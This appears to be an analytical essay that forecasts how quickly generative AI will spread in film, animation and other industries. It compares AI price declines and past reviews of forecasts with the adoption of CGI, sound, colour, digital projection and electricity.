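### Three forecasts that have come due

In November 2023, Jeffrey Katzenberg, who had run Disney's film studio and co-founded DreamWorks, told a conference in Singapore that a "world-class" animated film used to take 500 artists five years. He predicted that within three years it would take less than 10% of that. This would be a drop from 2,500 artist-years to under 250 by November 2026.

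*Gods Don't Give Gifts* took far less work. If all 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for the whole year, they did as much work as 47 people on 40-hour weeks, which is 1.9% of Katzenberg's figure. His figure is high, though, and the same amount of work is 8% of the 600 artist-years that Sony's Penny Finkelman Cox gave for a computer-animated feature.

But Katzenberg was talking about world-class films, and nobody has yet made one this way. Nothing suggests that Pixar made *Toy Story 5* with a tenth of its usual staff. Netflix had told Cartoon Brew that its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques, even while a smaller unit experimented with AI. Katzenberg's defenders could say that he was predicting what would be possible and not what studios would choose. Eyeline's estimate counts against that reading too, because models that do 60% to 70% of a shot can't remove 90% of the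 labour. **Katzenberg was right that a small team could make a feature by late 2026, and wrong about the quality.**

The makers of *Critterz*, an animated film backed by OpenAI, set an easier target than Katzenberg's 10%. In 2025 they planned to finish it in about nine months instead of three years, on a budget of $30 million (TechRadar's *This new OpenAI-backed movie has a budget of just $30 million*). The plan included human voices and original artwork. With a normal-sized crew, nine months would mean 25% of the usual labour. Reaching 10% would also have required a crew less than half the normal size.

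The $30 million planned for *Critterz* was about half what the first *Toy Story* cost after inflation, so the budget was less radical than TechRadar's comparison with the reported $200 million for Pixar's *Elio* made it sound. Digital Trends reported in 2026 that *Critterz* was heading to Cannes, which fits the planned schedule. But a film can go to Cannes to look for a distributor, so this doesn't establish that the makers finished on time or within $30 million. The forecast can be rated provisionally as "plausible" until they publish the final cost and the number of people who worked on the film.

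The job forecast is the hardest to assess. In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published *Future Unscripted*, a report for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups, based on a survey of 300 entertainment executives. It estimated that AI would disrupt about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21% of the total. The report counted a job as disrupted if AI could consolidate, replace or eliminate enough of its tasks, a weaker test than job loss, though news stories often described these as lost jobs.

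By that test, the forecast could be right even if nobody is laid off. AI has replaced some of the tasks of an effects artist whose software now fills in the background, or of a concept artist who starts from generated sketches. No official statistics measure such changes.

The forecast was probably much too high if it meant jobs lost to AI. Most use of generative AI in film and television in 2026 was partial, the five largest studios had not officially joined in, and some of the generated shots would not otherwise have been made. Hollywood did shed many jobs in these years, including 1,000 at Disney in a single round in April 2026, but companies were also merging and making fewer films. A 21% fall in employment would not by itself have confirmed the forecast, because it would not have shown how many of the jobs were lost to AI.

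## Using the history of computer graphics to forecast generative AI

Generative AI is getting cheaper much faster than computers did while Pixar waited to make *Toy Story*. A forecast based on CGI therefore has to separate the years film-makers spent waiting for affordable computers from the years they spent on everything else, because faster price falls automatically shorten only the wait.

### Waiting for computers and waiting for people

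The simplest way to separate them is to write the adoption lag as a sum:

lag = C + P

C is the time until computing becomes cheap enough for the job. P is the further time people need to learn the methods, rewrite contracts and reorganise companies.

Computer-animated features show the split between C and P most clearly. Film-makers first paid for CGI in *Futureworld* (1976), Pixar's founders judged that a whole feature had become affordable in 1991, and computer-animated features reached majority use in about 2002. C therefore lasted 15 years (1976 to 1991) and P lasted 11 (1991 to 2002). In live-action film, CGI became routine in about 1997, so P lasted only six years.

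The 1991 date comes from Pixar's recollections, and a different date would lengthen one part and shorten the other. Adding the two parts also assumes that most of the learning began once computers were affordable, but animators and programmers were learning throughout the 1980s. If they needed all 26 years regardless of what computers cost, cheaper computing would not speed up generative AI.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

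By the waiting-time formula from Pixar's early years, a 10,000-fold fall in cost takes 20 years if computers improve tenfold every five years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate

C = log(10,000) / log(13) = 3.6 years

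The size of the gap then has little effect on the forecast. A thousandfold fall, which Smith's rule implies for 1976 to 1991, would take 2.7 years. A forecaster who misjudged the gap by a factor of ten would be wrong by less than a year.

Roodman and Bye worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the price had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price of a given score fell 75-fold a year just after it was first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over those two years and then stays there, the price takes 4.2 years to fall 10,000-fold.

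Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what language models cost to run, cites 24.5-fold a year falls in cost on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. It also cites an earlier Epoch estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

| Yearly fall in price | Years for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.58-fold (Smith's rule) | 20 |
| 3.23-fold | 7.9 |
| 4.7-fold | 6.0 |
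| 13-fold | 3.6 |
| 24.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.3 |

Two readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised sensible objections in the comments. One pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it, and expected the cost of these steps to fall much more slowly. The other noted that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price.

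### What generated video costs

None of these estimates covers video. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sora 2 cost ten cents a second, according to *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026). Google charged seven cents for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 30% less than for its predecessor, according to AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026). The Chinese model Vidu Q4 started at 0.09 yuan, just over one cent, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*.

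Google would have to repeat its 30% cut every seven weeks to match the average fall that Roodman and Bye found. With one such cut a year, a 10,000-fold fall would take 26 years, longer than under Smith's rule.

List prices probably understate the improvement, because the product keeps changing. Google's new model makes clips of up to 15 seconds, up from ten. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that built-in sound became a baseline expectation within a year. Nobody seems to have tracked the price of video at constant quality.

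Prices can also rise. DoNews' *涨价与降价并存* (2026) reports that ByteDance raised prices on its consumer video service in spring 2026 because it was short of computing power. One user calculated that the price of a 15-second clip rose from 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03 yuan. In June, ByteDance offered businesses a smaller model at half the price of its standard one.

A film-maker pays the list price multiplied by the number of attempts. At ten cents a second and 100 attempts for every second kept, the video for a 90-minute film costs $54,000. Higgsfield spent $1 million on tokens for *The Cully Hill Boys*, enough to buy about 1,500 seconds of Sora 2 video for each second of the film. It may have used more expensive models or spent tokens on other tasks, but it probably also threw away a lot of footage. A tenfold fall in token prices would have cut the film's $2 million budget by $900,000, and a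 further tenfold fall would have cut it by only another $90,000.

Large studios can therefore already afford generated video, so their C is close to zero. Their main technical obstacle is control, which the two-part model does not include. Motion blur was a similar problem for Pixar.

### Forecast dates, and three tests

The forecasts below start in June 2023, when *Secret Invasion* became the first paid use, and set C at 3.6 years.

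| Milestone | P halved | P unchanged | P doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new animated features made mainly with generative AI | 2032 | 2038 | 2049 |
| Generated pictures routine in live-action effects | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 |

Setting C to zero brings every date forward by 3.6 years. Replacing one AI price estimate in the earlier table with another moves a date by less than seven years, but going from half of P to double moves the date for animated features by more than 16. **The forecast therefore depends mainly on how quickly people and institutions adapt.**

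One test of the model is when the first complete work appears. *Toy Story* came out four years after features became affordable. With C at 3.6 years, the model predicts the AI equivalent in early 2031, or early 2029 if production takes half as long. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is due for wide release in January 2027, well before both dates, partly because its crew needed one year instead of four. The test is arguably still open if the AI equivalent must match the quality of *Toy Story*.

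Games give a second test. If the logistic curves from the previous section continue, half of new Steam games will carry AI notices by about spring 2027, and half of surveyed game workers will use AI tools by about 2031. Both measures count any use, so they should rise earlier than routine use in effects. Even so, they suggest that the left-hand column is more accurate than the right-hand one.

The third test is less encouraging. Halving and doubling an 11-year P gives a range of 5.5 to 22 years. That range covers digital projection, but Hollywood converted to sound faster than that and to colour more slowly. The plausible range for P is therefore wider than the table suggests.

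### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the best-known argument that P will stay long. It separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or company's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process). They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so better models do not quickly lead to economic change.

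Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

They also distinguish the number of users from the amount of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 reply to critics, adds that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They concede that instant online delivery probably made diffusion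 slightly faster.

That example also supports the other side, because some of what looks like slow human learning is caused by products that require too much of people. Use of the thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. *Grand Theft Auto 6* likewise removed the choice of whether to use ray tracing.

The writer Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and he thinks the central question is whether AI systems will improve their own successors in an accelerating loop. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles, such as regulation and organisational habits, lie outside the AI system and would remain no matter how good its design became. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop starts.

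Their account fits CGI quite well. Subdivision surfaces, for example, had to wait nearly two decades for Pixar to build the missing tools. The account is much harder to test as a forecast. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would be pretty much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. Adoption in the early 2030s would count against a prediction of 2045, but they have not made that prediction.

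### Advantages that CGI lacked

Generative AI arrived in an industry that was already digital. Disney needed new scanners and software before it could colour drawings by computer, whereas an editor can drop a generated clip into a film like any other file. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so the step AI improves is often not the bottleneck. For example, making crowd scenes faster doesn't finish a film sooner if production is waiting for a star to be available.

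Viewers don't have to buy anything either, whereas 3D games needed a console in every home. This also makes AI easy to abandon, as colour was in the 1950s. AI companies now pay for the hardware, which sits in their data centres. When ByteDance opened its Seedance 2.0 model to everyone, the queue soon reached eight to ten hours.

The largest advantage may be that the same models are useful in almost every industry. The CGI companies of the 1980s depended on logos and commercials for income. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so film benefits from research that it could never have paid for. Competition also makes it hard for one company to keep prices high. At least one of the three best video models listed by gen-ai.news has open weights, which means anybody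 can download and run it.

But other industries compete with film for the same chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark summarises, thinks that as AI learns to do more valuable work, computing could become more than ten times as expensive, which would price out short AI videos. If costs otherwise fell 13-fold a year, a tenfold rise would cancel only about 11 months of progress, so it would be a serious setback only if that fall had already slowed.

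### Obstacles that CGI did not face

Generative AI gives users less control than computer graphics does, which is the strongest technical reason to expect it to spread more slowly. Having AI build editable scenes might help. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026) describes people using Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, to make videos by writing code. They can change a shot by editing a few lines instead of generating it again. GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and Unreal Engine, which film and games artists already use.

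So far this method has spread mainly in motion graphics, explanatory videos and small games, which are much less demanding than a close-up of an actor. It also makes the comparison between generative AI and CGI less clear, because a scene that an AI model builds in Blender is itself CGI. If the method succeeds, generative AI will spread partly by making CGI cheaper.

Legal risk is harder to avoid. Pixar clearly owned the pictures its renderer produced, but ownership of AI-generated pictures is less certain. A studio can reduce the risk by having people design its characters and using AI only for streets and crowds, where exclusive rights matter less. This gives little protection to works generated entirely by AI, which is one reason to expect a long gap between the forecast table's two rows, partial use and complete works.

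Hollywood's union contracts restrict some uses of AI, but they do not bind producers in other countries. 钛媒体 reports that Chinese makers of AI short dramas are already moving from cheap experiments to more polished work. Resistance in Hollywood could therefore affect who adopts AI first more than whether it spreads.

Audience dislike matters only if viewers know what they are watching. In December 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that American adults correctly identify AI images from recent models 54% of the time, compared with 71% for images from early models. If guessing would score 50%, these results are equivalent to recognising 8% of the recent images and 42% of the early ones, and guessing the rest. The images were still pictures, and moving faces give viewers more chances to notice a mistake.

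The dislike also varies by country. *AI: Loved Abroad, Doubted and Resisted at Home* (Parekh, 2026) describes a 34-country poll for The Economist in which nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said AI would improve their lives. AI was least popular in America and Europe. The poll covered AI in general, and someone who likes a chatbot may still want films made by people.

### Is AI a new kind of CGI?

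Hertzmann groups AI with CGI in his general argument about art technologies, and Soderbergh takes nearly the same view in defending his generated shots. The Academy in effect rejected the comparison when it refused to treat a fully generated feature as animation.

The best argument against the comparison is that AI can make decisions as well as carry them out. A CGI artist has to choose the shape of every cup in a scene, while a video model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. General AI models can make even more of the decisions. 深眸财经 reports that the video maker Nate Herk gave GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about the model's launch. The system researched the subject, wrote a script, generated a narrator with a cloned voice and edited the result.

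Demos wanted some of this in the 1980s, when he hoped to direct animation with typed commands. But he still expected a director to decide what the film needed.

If AI could make those decisions well, P might shrink far below half its old length, because a studio would not have to train hundreds of people in new methods. AI had not reached that point by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's real tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks came from a research group, so the results are only indirect evidence about film-making. For now, a forecast based on CGI seems reasonable for films that people direct, but much weaker for video that an AI system plans from beginning to end.

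### Firms and workers outside film

In the wider economy, too, AI adoption can look nearly complete or barely begun, depending on the milestone. Gordon (2026) reports in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI help at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

Growth rates are more informative. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) cites a survey in which 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. A logistic curve through those points has k = 0.33 and a 10-to-90 time of 13 years, close to the 11 years for computer-animated features. Todd forecasts that AI will assist with 12% of tasks by 2027. If he means the end of that year, the implied 10-to-90 time is also about 11 years. This estimate assumes that AI will eventually help with every task, which is doubtful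 for work such as plumbing.

Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly ask for measures of how often people use AI, because someone who tries a chatbot once a month has changed very little about their work.

Most companies do not seem to be making money from generative AI yet. Apollo's chief economist wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology and that productivity growth still showed no signs of speeding up, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). A Stanford panel concluded the next month that AI "is not yet paying its way", in the words of Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

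However, weak profits are poor evidence of weak adoption. Visual effects companies adopted CGI and still made little profit, because most of the savings went to their customers. The same may happen to any company whose rivals all use AI too. The missing productivity growth is harder to explain this way and fits the electricity example better.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of the slow-diffusion argument in August 2026, when he said that the economy has "so much inertia" and that forecasts had been too ambitious. He has an interest in calming people who fear for their jobs, but because his company sells AI, he also has reason to claim that everybody is adopting it. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk by a scholar of technology, calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal". On this view, early users show others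 what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is clearly useful.

CGI should be a fair guide for other industries that work in projects, such as advertising or architecture, where a company can change its methods with the next job. Mistakes in hospitals can harm patients, unlike mistakes in visual effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-detection tool that missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. For safety-critical work, film's P is probably a minimum. An office worker who needs nobody's permission to use a chatbot could adopt one much faster than a film crew could adopt CGI.

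### Too early about films, too late about AI

CGI's pioneers usually expected advances too soon. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most groups had made the opposite mistake. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and most of what they expected in six months happened within six to 18 months.

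Todd's own forecasts were far too low, even though he was more bullish than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. He also expected it to score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
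|---|---|---|---|
| Catmull, 1974: a computer-animated film | 10 years | 21 years | 2.1 |
| Digital Productions, about 1984: simulated features | 3 years | 11 years | 3.7 |
| Pixar, 1986: an affordable feature | 5 years | 5 years | 1.0 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | 29 years | Under 2 years | 0.06 |

The table includes different kinds of forecasts. The mathematics forecast was about what AI could do, while Digital Productions' was about finished films, which somebody had to finance, staff and sell. Todd found much smaller errors in forecasts of something closer to adoption. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

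The choice of forecasts matters too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by August 2026 were misses. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The list is skewed toward ambitious forecasts because people who make loud predictions tend to promise a lot. A panel of cautious experts may be equally skewed toward modest ones.

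*AI 2027* falls between the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. One year of progress in the scenario therefore took about 16 to 18 months in reality, a smaller error than Catmull's.

Doubling every expected wait, as Catmull's record might suggest, would have made most of the AI capability forecasts worse. Doubling would be sensible for a start-up that promises a finished product, such as Katzenberg's world-class film made with a tenth of the labour. The most accurate CGI forecasters were at Pixar, and they started from a measured trend and a fixed target. Todd likewise found that his forecasts improved once he trusted the faster trend in AI scores since 2024.

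### The dispute over reference classes

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the comparison between AI and past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically sound, because two technologies can have the same slow first decade and still develop very differently in the second.

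Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are only saying we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That still selects a reference class, and the choice can change the forecast by decades. Counting from June 2023, generative AI would reach majority use in 2026 if it spread as fast as sound did in Hollywood, in 2032 at the pace of digital projection, in 2044 at the pace of CGI effects, and in about 2063 at the pace of electricity.

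Each choice of reference class is defensible. Digital projection, like AI, can save money on every job; CGI has the same customers as AI; and electricity has the same range of uses. A forecaster who already expects fast or slow adoption can easily find a class that supports that view. Choosing the class before looking at its dates would help, but everyone in this debate already knows how long electricity took to spread.

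Rejecting all the classes does not solve the problem either, because it leaves only a detailed study of the case itself, the kind of evidence that Kahneman and Tversky found people trust too much. Their correction offers a compromise. The three years for sound, nine for digital projection, 17 for computer-animated features, 21 for CGI effects and roughly 30 for colour average 16. Suppose that a study of generative AI alone suggests eight years, about what the survey of game workers implies. If the analyst gives that study half the weight, the estimate is

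16 + 0.5 × (8 − 16) = 12 years

which puts majority use in film in 2035. A weight of 0.8 gives 2033, and 0.2 gives late 2037.

Compromises of this kind can fail too. Early in 2025, Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend in AI scores and the slower one before it. The fast trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. His caution was reasonable, because a trend seen in only two or three years of data could easily have been temporary. Generative video has also had only about two or three years since its first paid use.
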